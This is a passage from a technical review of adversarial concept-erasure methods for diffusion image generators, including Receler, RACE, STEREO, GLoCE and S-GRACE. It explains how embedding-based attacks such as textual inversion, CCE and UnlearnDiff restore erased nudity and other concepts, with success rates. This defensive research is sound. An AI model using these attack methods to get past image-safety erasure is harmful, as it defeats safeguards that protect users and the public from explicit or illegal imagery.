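GLoCE uses no adversarial training, yet its ASR on nudity prompts was zero under Ring-A-Bell and 39.44% under UnlearnDiff. The UnlearnDiff figure is only about nine points worse than CPE's, though the two aren't directly comparable because GLoCE erased 12 nudity keywords and CPE erased four.

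| | Receler | CPE | GLoCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the module acts | Output of each cross-attention layer | Key and value projections | Image features at layer outputs |
| What controls its strength during generation | No separate gate | A gate on the prompt embedding | A gate on the image features |
| Added parameters per concept | About 3.2 million | 75,000 for a celebrity or style; 295,000 for a nudity keyword | 75,000 to 100,000 |
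| How several modules combine | Average of all outputs | Highest gate for each prompt token | Highest gate for each image feature vector |

CPE and GLoCE, in the last row, avoid Receler's averaging problem by applying only the module with the highest gate, so its correction keeps its full strength however many other modules are present. After CPE erased 50 celebrities this way, the classifier recognised them in 0.37% of images and recognised 100 other celebrities in 88.26%, close to the original model's 90.86%. The rule could fail when one token or image patch belongs to two erased concepts, such as an erased celebrity painted in an erased style, because only one correction would apply. Receler's erasers have no gates, so anyone using this rule with Receler would have to add them.

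### Transformer-based generators

Receler places an eraser after each cross-attention layer, a position with no exact equivalent in some newer models. In Stable Diffusion 3, text tokens and image positions pass through one joint attention operation, where each can draw on all the others. The closest match would be an eraser on the outputs for the image positions. Those outputs already mix information from the prompt and the rest of the picture, so the eraser would receive more visual information than it does in the U-Net. That might help against odd embeddings, but also make the correction harder to confine to the target. Huang and colleagues tested Receler only on Stable Diffusion's U-Net.

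CPE would need more rebuilding to work with Stable Diffusion 3. It computes one gate from a fixed prompt embedding and shares it across all cross-attention layers, but Stable Diffusion 3 updates its text tokens from block to block. GLoCE should be easier to adapt because it needs only a layer's output and some example images.

Lee, Lim and Chun tested GLoCE on Stable Diffusion 3, again with prompts that named two celebrities. In their sample images, such as one of Barack Obama beside Bob Marley, GLoCE replaces the erased person and preserves more of the rest of the picture than ESD does. This shows that a small added module can work in a transformer-based generator. It is weak evidence that Receler would work there too, because Receler's eraser is in a different position and has no gate, and much of Receler's robustness comes from adversarial training.

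## Learning adversarial prompts during training

Receler, RACE and STEREO search for adversarial prompts by freezing the model and using gradients to change some of the numbers in the prompt's embedding until the model's prediction moves back towards the concept. Training then erases the concept that the changed embedding recovered.

All three methods search over vectors because gradient-based optimisation works by making small changes, and there are no words partway between "car" and "truck". Attacks that must produce real words are also slow. When Srivatsan and colleagues tested UnlearnDiff, they optimised over 50 timesteps and ran the attack for 40 iterations. Repeating that thousands of times during training would take too long.

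### Receler's appended vectors

Huang and colleagues leave the concept's embedding c as it is and append some extra vectors, v. The search adjusts only v, to reduce

‖ε(zₜ, [c; v], t) − ε\*(zₜ, c, t)‖²

averaged over latents and timesteps. Here ε is the model with its erasers in place and ε\* is the original. In the earlier numerical example, the original model predicted 0.5 for the concept and negative guidance set a target of −0.1. Training the eraser moves the prediction for c towards −0.1, and the search looks for a v that brings it back to 0.5.

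The erased model, prompted with c, generates the latents, so the search needs no images. The search works even if a latent shows no trace of a car, because the original model, when prompted with "car", still predicts noise that would lead towards one.

In cross-attention, the appended vectors have their own keys and values and compete with the concept's tokens for attention. The loss doesn't limit the vectors' size, so in principle they could receive nearly all of the attention weight and replace most of the layer's output.

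On the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the search cut the share of paraphrased prompts that still produced the erased object from 34.9% to 20.9% without the concept mask, and from 26.3% to 17.6% with it. The paraphrases are ordinary English, so training against vectors that need not match any text also helped against normal wording.

One limit of the search is that its reference is the original model's prediction for the chosen word. If the model only weakly associates "automobile" with jeeps and taxis, this reference does little to guide the search toward vectors that recover them. The main paper also doesn't define a test for whether the search succeeded, such as generating an image and checking it for the concept.

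### RACE's small shift

RACE adds a perturbation δ to the concept's embedding and limits each of its coordinates to between −0.1 and 0.1. These limits form a box around c. Within it, the search minimises

‖n − ε(zₜ, c + δ, t)‖²

which is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, except that the optimiser changes the prompt and not the weights. Kim and colleagues run the following procedure in every training step:

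1. Draw random noise n and a random timestep t between 1 and 1,000. Starting from n, denoise as far as t with the concept's prompt to obtain zₜ.
2. Fill δ with random values from the box.
3. Calculate how the loss changes with δ, and move every coordinate by 0.025 in the direction that lowers it.
4. Pull any coordinate that has left the box back to the boundary.
5. After ten rounds of steps 3 and 4, update the model's weights using c + δ.

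This is projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers. Ten steps of 0.025 can move a coordinate by up to 0.25, and the box is 0.2 wide, so a coordinate can reach either side from any starting point. The search always stops after ten steps, whether or not it has recovered the concept. RACE starts from a model trained with ESD, then runs 3,000 training steps for styles and explicit content or 2,000 for objects, with a new δ at each step.

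The paper is inconsistent about where zₜ comes from. Its equation uses the latent of an image that shows the erased concept, but its algorithm takes no image as input and follows step 1 above. Kim and colleagues also state that RACE needs no extra images, so they probably ran the algorithm. If so, the search may receive little information about the concept, because an ESD model prompted with "nudity" mostly produces latents without nudity, and n is random noise. Receler's loss avoids this problem by taking its reference from the original model.

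### Why one timestep might be enough

Textual inversion fits an embedding across many timesteps, whereas RACE uses a single timestep for each search. Kim and colleagues justify this by treating the diffusion model as a classifier.

Suppose an image x could belong to any of several prompts c₁, c₂ and so on, all equally likely beforehand. Bayes's rule makes the probability of each prompt proportional to the probability that the model generates x from it. A diffusion model can't calculate that probability directly, but its noise-prediction error gives an approximation. If Eᵢ is the average squared error with prompt cᵢ, then

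p(cᵢ | x) ≈ exp(−Eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ)

The prompt that gives the lowest error when the model predicts the noise is the most likely label. For example, if two prompts have errors of 2 and 3, the first gets a probability of about 73%. An earlier method, Diffusion Classifier, uses this rule and can classify images from a single timestep.

Textual inversion then amounts to a targeted attack on the classifier, because it keeps the image fixed and changes the label until it fits. Kim and colleagues reasoned that if one timestep is enough to classify an image, it might also be enough to attack the model. They tested this on an ESD model with nudity erased, using 142 prompts and timesteps at intervals of 100. For each timestep, they denoised normally up to that point, optimised δ there, and used c + δ for the rest of the generation. The concept came back, and the ASR tended to rise beyond timestep 500.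 Generation runs from timestep 1,000 down to 0, so a δ found at 900 affects much more of the process than one found at 100. The attack also worked on ESD models with Van Gogh and churches erased.

The analogy with classification is imperfect because the attack fits its label to the noise sample, whereas a classifier compares labels chosen before the noise is sampled. The attack can therefore find a δ that works for one latent and one noise sample but has little effect on others. This matters less in training than in a real attack, because RACE updates the model on the same latent and timestep it used to find δ. Over 3,000 updates, it also covers many different timesteps.

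### What the box allows

Stable Diffusion pads each prompt to 77 tokens, and the encoder outputs 768 numbers for each, so δ has 77 × 768 = 59,136 coordinates. The box allows a shift of length up to 0.1 × √59,136 ≈ 24.3 for the whole prompt and 0.1 × √768 ≈ 2.8 for a single token. If the token's coordinates have a typical size of 1, the single-token shift is at most a tenth of the vector's length.

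The search can succeed without moving any coordinate far, because small shifts can have a large combined effect when they all push the same way. As a simplified example, suppose a feature of the output is the sum of all 59,136 coordinates, each weighted by +1 or −1. A random δ from the box would typically change the sum by about 14. A δ that moves every coordinate as far as the box allows, in the direction of its weight's sign, would change it by 5,914, about 420 times as much.

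The box is very narrow in another sense, because a different prompt lies inside it only if all 59,136 of its coordinates are within 0.1 of the corresponding coordinates for "nudity". Few real prompts are likely to meet that condition, and "erotic" almost certainly doesn't. RACE's resistance to text-prompt attacks must therefore come mostly from erasure that spreads beyond the region it searches.

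### Keeping the perturbation out of the target

Once the search has found δ, RACE trains the model to reduce

‖ε(zₜ, c + δ, t) − target‖²

where the target is ESD's negative-guidance target. The model under training receives c + δ, while the frozen original still computes the target from c. Kim and colleagues compared this with putting c + δ in both places. That version had an FID of 33.12, against 25.16 for RACE, and its CLIP score was 0.726 against 0.745. On ordinary nudity prompts its ASR was 0.08 against 0.05, a difference of about four images out of 142. The image-quality advantage is clear, but the difference in erasure is too small to say much.

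The target probably uses c rather than c + δ because the search fits δ to the erased model, and the same vector may affect the original model's prediction differently. In the running example, the original predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the concept, so at η = 1 the target is −0.1. Suppose c + δ makes the original predict 0.9 because δ also introduces some unrelated content. If the target used c + δ, it would become 0.2 − (0.9 − 0.2) = −0.5, and training would push the erased model away from the unrelated content too. With c, the target at a given latent and timestep is the same for every δ, which is −0.1 in this example.

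### An ambiguous table in the RACE supplement

Kim and colleagues measured their attack success rate (ASR) under different settings to choose the box size and the number of steps. Each cell below gives the ASR after 10 steps, then after 20.

| Row label | Limit of 0.05 | Limit of 0.1 | Limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Nudity | 94%, 94% | 96%, 99% | 99%, 97% |
| RACE-Violence | 96%, 95% | 98%, 99% | 100%, 99% |
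| RACE-Illegal | 92%, 95% | 97%, 97% | 100%, 97% |
| RACE-VanGogh | 88%, 90% | 88%, 92% | 88%, 94% |
| RACE-Church | 70%, 74% | 86%, 82% | 90%, 96% |
| RACE-GolfBall | 74%, 32% | 82%, 56% | 96%, 74% |
| RACE-Parachute | 60%, 56% | 68%, 76% | 88%, 90% |

Elsewhere in the paper, "RACE-Nudity" means a model from which RACE has erased nudity. If it means the same here, the attack that RACE trains against still restores nudity in 96% of cases when run at the same strength.

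The accompanying text suggests a different reading. When discussing how to choose the attack's settings, it describes the 0.2 limit as slightly outperforming 0.1, so it treats a high ASR as a good result. Developers have to choose those settings before training a RACE model, and the paper's other tests of the single-timestep attack used ESD models. The row labels may only show which RACE model each set of results was for.

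The paper never states which models were attacked. High numbers don't rule out the literal reading, because learned-embedding attacks also defeat RACE in other tests. The table is therefore poor evidence either for or against RACE's robustness. The code is public, and running the ten-step attack on an ESD model and a RACE model with the same concept erased would settle the question.

There may also be a copying error. The 10-step figures for golf balls are identical to the 20-step figures for churches, and doubling the steps greatly reduces the ASR only for golf balls.

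### STEREO's new token

Srivatsan and colleagues use full textual inversion. The original model first generates a gallery of images that show the target concept. The search adds a new token to the vocabulary, gives it a vector v, and adjusts v to reduce

‖n − ε(zₜ, p(v), t)‖²

where p(v) is the encoded prompt containing the new token. This looks like RACE's loss, but zₜ is now a gallery image's latent with a known amount of noise n added. The image shows the concept, so v has to help the current model explain a picture that it should no longer be able to draw.

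The search runs for 3,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.005, one image at a time. It updates the same v throughout, so the vector has to work across many images, timesteps and noise samples. RACE, by contrast, discards δ after ten steps on a single latent.

STEREO does not limit how far v can move from any existing word, but v has only 768 coordinates and passes through the text encoder before reaching the U-Net. The search can therefore reach distant parts of the embedding space, but only those the encoder can produce from one new token. RACE can change each of the 59,136 coordinates of the encoder's output separately, but only slightly.

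Srivatsan and colleagues argue that earlier adversarial training leaves "blind spots", regions of the embedding space that still lead to the concept. A search without a distance limit should find more of them. This search is almost the same procedure as the CCE attack they later use to test STEREO, although they use different galleries for training and testing.

To build the gallery, the developer doesn't need photographs but must generate and store images of whatever the model is supposed to stop drawing. For some kinds of illegal content, that may itself be a crime. The images also need varied backgrounds, because if every church in the gallery stands under a blue sky, v could come to represent the sky as well.

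### Reach, cost and images

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, timed the search and erasure stages of all three methods.

| | Receler | RACE | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search adjusts | Vectors appended to the concept's embedding | All 59,136 coordinates of the concept's embedding | The 768 coordinates of one new token |
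| Distance limit | None | 0.1 per coordinate | None |
| What the prediction should match | The original model's prediction for the concept | Random noise n at one latent | The noise added to gallery images |
| Images needed | None | None, according to the algorithm | A gallery made by the original model |
| When the search stops | No success test in the main paper | After 10 steps | After 3,000 iterations |
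| Search time | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Erasure time | 30 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 minutes |

Each search in RACE takes only ten gradient steps, and Kim and colleagues describe it as computationally efficient. But RACE runs a search in every training step, so 3,000 searches take 30,000 gradient steps. STEREO takes 6,000 gradient steps to learn its two tokens.

Srivatsan and colleagues measured a bigger difference in total time on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, where RACE took 113 minutes and STEREO took 42. The RACE figure includes 41 minutes to train the ESD model it starts from. The remaining 72 minutes match the total from Yin and colleagues, who apparently left that stage out. Yin and colleagues also list 1,000 adversarial embeddings for RACE, but its published settings imply 3,000, so their timing may come from a shorter run.

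### Whether the learned prompts represent the concept

A search can lower its loss without finding a useful adversarial prompt. To investigate this, Yin and colleagues wrote 200 prompts that produce each target concept and measured how far each method's adversarial embeddings lay from the centre of that set.

For nudity, the distance was 188 for both RACE and Receler, 138 for CPE, 108 for AdvUnlearn and 23 for S-GRACE, Yin and colleagues' own method. UnlearnDiff's success rate against the trained models fell in the same order, from 47% for RACE to 13% for S-GRACE. Yin and colleagues conclude that erasure works better when the adversarial embeddings lie closer to the concept.

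Their results for other concepts are much weaker evidence for this. For churches, RACE and Receler were again equally far from the centre, at about 205, but UnlearnDiff succeeded 38% of the time against RACE and only 6% against Receler. For violence, CPE's embeddings were closer than RACE's, but the attack succeeded more often against CPE (91%) than against RACE (68%). The methods also train different parts of the model, so the differences in attack success can't be attributed to the quality of the search alone.

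The distances may mostly reflect the starting word. RACE and Receler had almost identical distances for every concept, although their searches share little beyond keeping the concept's embedding. Yin and colleagues average the vectors in each embedding, and RACE's box allows that average to move by at most 2.8. If Yin and colleagues measured distance on the same scale, nearly all of RACE's distance of 188 must come from the gap between the word "nudity" and the centre of the 200 prompts. That would fit the *AEGIS* account, in which the word lies away from the centre of its cluster.

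S-GRACE tries to close that gap in two ways. Its search starts from several related phrases that a language model suggests, and its loss has a second term that keeps the encoded adversarial prompt close to the original encoding of the concept:

‖n − ε(zₜ, c′, t)‖² + ‖T(c′) − T\*(p)‖²

Here c′ is the adversarial prompt, p is the concept's own prompt, and T and T\* are the current and original text encoders. S-GRACE learns 32 adversarial prompts in four rounds, each of which learns eight prompts in ten steps.

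An ablation gives better evidence that search quality matters, because it leaves the erasure stage unchanged. When S-GRACE started from random values instead of related phrases, its ASR was 14% for both nudity and churches. When Yin and colleagues also removed the second term, the ASR rose to 74% for nudity and 94% for churches. Increasing the number of prompts from 16 to 32 lowered the ASR for nudity from 45% to 13%, but using 64 lowered it only to 12%. FID rose from 13.10 with 16 prompts to 15.01 with 32 and 15.96 with 64.

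Yin and colleagues also tested averaging the loss over fewer samples. They attacked partly erased ESD models, generated images from the resulting embeddings, and used CLIP to score how well the images matched the target concept. For Van Gogh, a search with few samples did almost as well as a full one (27.24 against 27.27). For nudity, using fewer samples lowered the score from 26.16 to 23.35. Adding the second term raised it only to 24.00 and slightly worsened the match to the concept's overall distribution. This suggests that RACE's reliance on a single sample is a bigger drawback for some concepts than for others.

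Their derivation of the attack loss may explain this. A true attack on the classifier would maximise the probability of the adversarial label relative to all other labels. Yin and colleagues use an inequality to separate the terms, then drop those that don't depend on the adversarial embedding. Only the noise-prediction error remains, and an embedding can reduce it by describing the background. This is more likely with a single latent than when the loss is averaged over many images of the concept, because those images share the concept but have different backgrounds.

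Developers can check for this problem by generating an image from each adversarial prompt before training on it. When Yin and colleagues did this for S-GRACE, the prompts for "violence" and "illegal activity" didn't produce the concept in any round, and the final models were easy to attack. The prompts for "church" and "Van Gogh" failed only in later rounds, because the first two rounds had already removed almost all of the concept. Average CLIP scores were similar for "church" (20.22) and "illegal activity" (20.83), so they didn't reveal this difference. The first round is the most informative one to check, because a failure there can't be the result of successful erasure.

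Even a search that stays close to the concept may leave other ways to recover it. CCE still recovered nudity from S-GRACE in 60% of cases. Yin and colleagues attribute this to S-GRACE using a single sample, whereas CCE uses many. STEREO's search also uses many samples, but it takes 33 minutes, compared with 1.2 minutes for S-GRACE.

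## Alternating search and erasure, or searching first and erasing once

Each search fits an adversarial prompt to one version of the model, and the next erasure changes that model. A developer therefore has to decide how often to search again and whether to keep earlier prompts, and Receler, RACE and STEREO differ on both.

### The three schedules

Receler alternates between a short search and a single update of the eraser:

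```
create an eraser E and 16 extra vectors v
repeat:
    adjust v for 50 steps, so that the concept's prompt plus v restores the concept
    update E once, to erase what that prompt produces
keep the original U-Net and E
```

RACE runs a new search inside every update of the U-Net:

```
load weights from which ESD has already erased the concept
repeat 3,000 times (2,000 for objects):
    draw new noise, a new timestep and a random shift δ
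    adjust δ for 10 steps
    update the U-Net once on the shifted prompt, then discard δ
keep the final U-Net
```

STEREO alternates only to collect prompts, then starts again from the original weights:

```
prompts = [the concept's own prompt]
repeat K times (K = 2 in the 2025 version):
    freeze a copy of the current U-Net
    update the U-Net for 200 steps, with targets from the frozen copy
    learn a new token for 3,000 steps and add it to prompts
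restore the original U-Net
update it for 200 steps, drawing one of the prompts at random each time
keep the final U-Net
```

Receler creates v once and carries it over, so every search after the first begins from a prompt that worked shortly before. This saves steps, but training then follows a single line of attack. RACE's random restarts give more variety, though each search has only ten steps. Neither method deliberately returns to its old prompts, so a later update could make one of them work again. STEREO's final erasure trains on all the stored prompts together, which makes this less likely.

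Searching for longer before each update does not always help. Huang and colleagues varied the number of search steps in Receler and measured how often paraphrased prompts still produced the erased CIFAR-10 class. The rate was 24.9% with 10 steps, 17.6% with 50 and 23.3% with 100. Without any adversarial search it was 26.3%, so most of the benefit seen at 50 steps was lost at 10 and at 100. A long search may fit v so closely to the current eraser that the eraser learns to block that one prompt and little else. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since the gap between 50 and 100 steps is about 85 images out of 1,500. Huang and colleagues chose 50 steps using the same kind of paraphrased prompts that they report results on, so 17.6% may be slightly too low.

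### Why STEREO discards its first model

STEREO's first stage badly damages the model. In the nudity experiment, FID rose from 14.13 for the original model to 50.32 after the last search round. The 2024 version of the paper by Srivatsan and colleagues described the resulting model as highly robust but much less useful for other content. "Highly robust" is too generous, because CCE still recovered nudity in 52 of the 95 test images (54.73%), though this was fewer than the 82 images on which plain ESD failed.

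Part of the remaining vulnerability comes from the order of the loop. Every round ends with a search, so the first stage never erases the last prompt it finds, and only the final erasure uses that prompt.

The damage has more to do with where each round gets its target. Receler and RACE always compute the negative-guidance target from the original model. In STEREO's first stage, the target comes from a frozen copy of the current model, which earlier rounds have already altered. Rearranging the formula for negative guidance shows why this is a problem:

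target = (1 + η) × unconditional − η × conditional

In the running example, the target at η = 1 is −0.1. Suppose the first round accidentally lowers the unconditional prediction from 0.2 to 0.15. An adversarial prompt that restores the conditional prediction to 0.5 then has a target of 2 × 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.2. The 0.05 error in the unconditional prediction becomes a 0.1 error in the target. The second round trains towards that target, and its own side effects carry over into the copy that the third round would use. No term in the first-stage loss pulls the model back towards the original.

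One reason to use the current model as the reference is that the search fits each new prompt to it, so its response to that prompt should show the concept. The original model might respond to the same vector differently.

STEREO's algorithm listing uses the concept's own prompt in every round's erasure step, whereas the paper's text adds the newly found prompt to the next erasure. By the same arithmetic, if the first round worked perfectly, "nudity" would now give −0.1. Erasing "nudity" again, with the target taken from that model, would set a target of 2 × 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.5, which is the original prediction, so the second round would teach the model the concept again. A new prompt that gives 0.5 would get the intended target of −0.1, so the version in the text is safer to follow when reimplementing STEREO.

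Starting again from the original weights removes the accumulated errors but doesn't prevent new damage. In the 2024 version, Srivatsan and colleagues tried a single erasure with the stored prompts and ESD's ordinary target. FID reached 38.06, and CCE still succeeded 35.78% of the time. With STEREO's final objective, which adds anchor prompts, FID was 25.44 and CCE succeeded 4.21% of the time. So erasing learned prompts with plain negative guidance does considerable harm even in one pass, and the schedule explains only part of STEREO's better image quality. A cleaner test of the schedule would repeat the first stage with every target taken from the original model and compare the resulting FID with 50.32.

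### How many prompts the final erasure needs

The 2025 version compares final erasures that use different numbers of learned prompts in addition to the word "nudity".

| Learned prompts stored | CCE attack success rate | Images showing nudity, out of 95 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.31% | 44 | 11.58 |
| 1 | 8.42% | 8 | 13.09 |
| 2 | 4.21% | 4 | 15.70 |

The first learned prompt accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The second prevents only four more images and raises FID by 2.61, compared with 1.51 for the first. Four images are weak evidence, particularly because CCE learns one embedding for each erased model and adds it to all 95 test prompts, so a single unlucky run could produce the whole difference between eight images and four. Repeating CCE with several random starts would show whether the second prompt improves erasure enough to justify the increase in FID.

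With no learned prompts, the erased model has an FID of 11.58, better than the original's 14.13. Erasing nudity is unlikely to have improved the model's pictures of everyday scenes in general, and fine-tuning can move the image statistics behind FID in either direction. The rise in FID from one row to the next is therefore more informative than any comparison with the original model. The paper also gives the final model's FID as 15.07 in one table and 15.70 in two others, probably because someone swapped two digits.

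The 2024 version contains a longer series, with an earlier form of the final objective.

| Learned prompts stored | CCE | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.89% | 17.89% | 18.14 | 30.42 |
| 2 | 29.47% | 4.21% | 24.26 | 29.88 |
| 3 | 4.21% | 1.05% | 25.44 | 29.38 |
| 4 | 1.05% | 3.15% | 26.17 | 28.88 |
| 5 | 0.00% | 4.21% | 29.66 | 28.68 |

Srivatsan and colleagues settled on three prompts. Adding more kept reducing CCE's success, while Ring-A-Bell's rose slightly, from one image to four. That rise is small enough to be noise, but a fourth or fifth learned embedding shows no sign of helping against this text-prompt attack.

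The 2025 version reached the same CCE result with two prompts and much less damage. FID for nudity fell from 25.44 to 15.70, and the CLIP score rose from 29.38 to 30.23. Much of the improvement must come from the revised final objective, because the 2024 version had a CCE of 29.47% with two prompts. The main 2024 experiments compare STEREO with baselines that don't use adversarial training, such as ESD and UCE, whereas the 2025 version adds RACE, AdvUnlearn and RECE. A figure quoted for STEREO can therefore be ambiguous without the version.

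### Whether two searches are thorough

Srivatsan and colleagues call STEREO's first stage "Search Thoroughly Enough". It stops after K rounds instead of continuing until a new search fails, which would be a natural test of thoroughness. When it stops, CCE still recovers nudity more than half the time.

The low attack success rate after the final erasure is also inconclusive, because it depends on much more than the stored prompts. With the same two prompts, CCE succeeded 41.05% of the time when the final erasure used one anchor prompt, and 4.21% of the time when it used 200. A good final objective can evidently spread the erasure well beyond the prompts it trains on. This is useful to a developer, but it means that the 4.21% rate reflects both the search and the final erasure.

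There is also reason to expect many more adversarial prompts. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) found weaknesses throughout the prompt embedding space of erased models and traced them to the original model. If that is right, two prompts can't cover the space, and starting the final erasure from the original weights brings back all the original weaknesses. The final erasure would then have to remove them by generalising from those two prompts.

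STEREO's search is also greedy, in that it learns one prompt per version of the model. Running it five times on the same version, with different starting vectors and galleries, would show whether the five prompts are close together or scattered. One prompt per round might be enough if they were close together, but if they were scattered, a second round would find just one more of many. The number of rounds should depend on how scattered the prompts are, which may well differ between nudity and a narrow object class such as the tench, a freshwater fish that Srivatsan and colleagues also erased.

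If a developer chooses K by adding prompts until CCE fails, and then reports CCE's success rate, they are using the same attack for tuning and testing. Separate galleries reduce this overlap but don't remove it. The developer could instead choose K with one attack and run the final test with a different one that uses different starting points and a longer search.

### What each schedule costs

STEREO appears to need much less compute than RACE, judging by the number of updates. It runs 6,000 search steps against RACE's 30,000, and it updates the U-Net only 600 times, with 200 updates for each of the two trial erasures and 200 for the final one.

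The timings by Srivatsan and colleagues, averaged over three runs of nudity erasure, break down by stage as follows.

| Method | First stage (minutes) | Second stage (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | – | 41.27 | 41.27 |
| RACE | 41.27 (training ESD) | 71.90 | 113.17 |
| AdvUnlearn, fast version | – | 146.62 | 146.62 |
| STEREO | 34.06 (collecting prompts) | 7.74 | 41.80 |
| RECE | 0.01 (closed-form UCE edit) | 0.37 | 0.38 |

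STEREO takes almost exactly as long as plain ESD, even though it performs thousands of extra search steps. If the ESD run used its usual 1,000 updates, each took about 2.5 seconds. STEREO's final 200 updates took about 2.3 seconds each. At that speed, two trial erasures would take 15.5 minutes, leaving roughly 18.6 minutes of the first stage for 6,000 search steps, or 0.19 seconds per step. An erasure update therefore takes about as long as 12 search steps. The likely reason is that ESD-style training has to partly denoise an image before each update, while textual inversion can add noise to a gallery image in one operation.

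These estimates make RACE's measured time look too short. The 71.90 minutes would be 1.4 seconds per update over 3,000 updates, less than an ESD update takes without any search. Over 1,000 updates, it would be 4.3 seconds each, close to the 4.4 seconds that one ESD update and ten search steps should take. That fits the 1,000 adversarial embeddings that Yin's group listed for RACE. At the published 3,000 updates, RACE would need about 216 minutes plus the initial ESD training, or a little over four hours. This estimate relies on other methods' timings, so it would be worth timing a hundred updates before a full run.

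RECE can alternate between search and erasure quickly because neither step needs gradient training. Gong et al., in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, solve for a new embedding of the concept with one formula, erase it with another, and repeat. They report that the whole process takes three seconds, while Srivatsan and colleagues measured about 23 seconds. Developers therefore can't judge how long a method will take from the number of rounds alone, because they also need to know how long each round takes. However, RECE was much easier to attack than STEREO in Srivatsan and colleagues' experiments.

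The 2024 version of STEREO listed its search time as a limitation. In the 2025 timings, a single concept takes only 42 minutes on one graphics card, so the limitation matters mainly to someone who wants to erase many concepts, since each one needs its own gallery and searches.

### Signs that a schedule is failing

A falling training loss is poor evidence of progress, because the loss covers only the prompts that the schedule uses. The checks below are based on how the three schedules work, and most take minutes.

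With Receler, the developer can save a copy of v every hundred updates and regularly test all the saved copies against the current eraser. If old copies start to restore the concept again, the eraser and the search are repeating a cycle. Training on a random choice from the saved copies, as STEREO does in its final stage, should help. The developer can also record how far each 50-step search lowers its loss. If the loss barely falls but paraphrased prompts still produce the concept, v is probably stuck, and restarting it from random values would give the eraser something new to train against.

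RACE's training could appear to succeed while prompts outside the small box it searches still produce the erased concept. Running a full textual inversion every 500 updates would reveal this. If inversion recovers the concept when RACE's ten-step search no longer does, more updates of the same kind are unlikely to stop the prompts that inversion finds.

In STEREO's first stage, the developer should generate images from each stored prompt with both the current model and the original. The current model's images show whether the search worked. The original's images show what the final erasure will target, because that target comes from the original model's response to the stored prompt. Suppose a token produces nudity in the current model but a blurred landscape in the original. The final erasure would then push the model away from blurred landscapes. This becomes more likely as the first stage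 does more damage to the model, because the learned token may compensate for that damage as well as describe the concept. Damage at an FID of 50 is therefore a concern, even though STEREO later discards the damaged model.

With all three methods, the developer can easily spot damage by generating 50 images from the same everyday captions and random seeds after each round and comparing them with the original model's. A more sensitive measure is the squared difference between the edited and original models' noise predictions for an empty prompt, averaged over a fixed set of latents. This difference should rise with each round in STEREO's first stage. In RACE and Receler, it should level off as the model approaches its fixed target, so a steady rise late in training is a reason to stop and return to an earlier checkpoint.

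## Keeping other content intact

The ESD loss has no term that penalises damage to the model's other content, and adversarial training tends to make that damage worse. Kim and colleagues erased one object class at a time and then prompted each model for images of other classes. With parachutes erased, a classifier recognised the requested class in 57% of the ESD model's images but only 41% of the RACE model's. The figures were 45% and 35% with golf balls erased, and 57% and 53% with churches erased. RACE erases a neighbourhood of embeddings around the concept, and Kim and colleagues suspect that this also affects nearby concepts.

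### Receler's concept mask

When a developer erases "car", the negative-guidance target differs from the unconditional prediction wherever the word affects the picture. That includes the car itself, but also the road and buildings that the original model tends to draw around cars. The erasing loss alone rewards changes to all of them. Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty, which they call concept-localized regularization, on corrections outside the region where the concept seems to be. The training code calculates it as follows:

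1. Run the frozen original model on a latent with the concept's prompt, and keep the attention maps for the concept's words.
2. Average these maps over the U-Net layers whose width and height are a quarter of the latent's. A 512-pixel image has a latent of 64 by 64, so these maps are 16 by 16.
3. Set each position whose average reaches a threshold τ to 1, and every other position to 0. This gives the concept mask.
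4. Resize the mask to fit each eraser's output, and penalise whatever the eraser adds where the mask is 0.

In symbols, the mask at row i and column j is

Mᵢⱼ = 1 if (1/|S|) Σₛ Aˢᵢⱼ ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

where S is the set of layers and Aˢ is the attention map from layer s. The penalty is

(1/L) Σₗ ‖oˡ ⊙ (1 − M̃ˡ)‖²

where L is the number of layers, oˡ is the eraser's correction in layer l, M̃ˡ is the resized mask, and ⊙ multiplies the two position by position.

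This example uses a 4 by 4 map, one layer, and one number per position instead of the usual hundreds. The threshold is 0.4.

```
average attention          mask         eraser's correction
0.05  0.05  0.10  0.05     0 0 0 0       0.1   0.0   0.0   0.1
0.10  0.45  0.50  0.10     0 1 1 0       0.0  -0.6  -0.5   0.2
0.15  0.60  0.70  0.30     0 1 1 0       0.0  -0.7  -0.8  -0.4
0.05  0.10  0.15  0.05     0 0 0 0       0.0   0.0   0.1   0.0
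```

The four corrections inside the mask add nothing to the penalty, although their squares add up to 1.74. The five outside it give a penalty of 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.23. During training, the penalty pushes those five numbers toward zero and does not affect the four inside the mask. In a layer twice as wide, each mask cell would become a 2 by 2 block. The resizing method, bicubic interpolation, blurs the mask's edges, so the penalty is smaller for corrections just outside the car's outline than for those far away.

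### Where the mask falls short

The penalty depends on accurate attention maps. In the example, the correction of −0.4 is at a position with attention 0.30, which might be the car's bonnet. If so, the penalty is largest for a correction that the erasure needs, because the position falls outside the mask and contributes 0.16 of the total penalty of 0.23. Lowering the threshold τ to 0.3 would include the position in the mask and reduce the penalty to 0.07, but in other pictures it might also include the road.

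The maps may also become less informative during training, because the latents come from the model with its eraser in place and should eventually stop containing cars. The original model might then attend to wherever it would start drawing a car, or its attention might stay below τ everywhere. If it stays below τ, the mask is empty and the penalty discourages the eraser from acting at all. Overlaying the mask on decoded latents early and late in training would show which happens.

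An artist's style poses a different problem, because Van Gogh's brushwork fills the canvas. If attention to his name is high everywhere, the mask covers the whole image and the penalty disappears. If attention is too thinly spread to reach the threshold anywhere, the penalty covers the whole image and opposes the erasure. A map of positions can't separate how something is painted from what the painting shows. Huang and colleagues measure locality for objects and nudity, but provide only sample images for Van Gogh.

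The mask also isn't used during generation, when the cross-attention output alone determines whether the eraser acts. An eraser for "dog" is trained to preserve the backgrounds of pictures made from the prompt "dog", but it is never trained on a cat made from the prompt "cat", so it won't necessarily leave the cat unchanged.

The results for individual CIFAR-10 classes fit this. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the right object when paraphrased prompts asked for the nine classes not erased. It covers six of the ten erased classes and the average for all ten.

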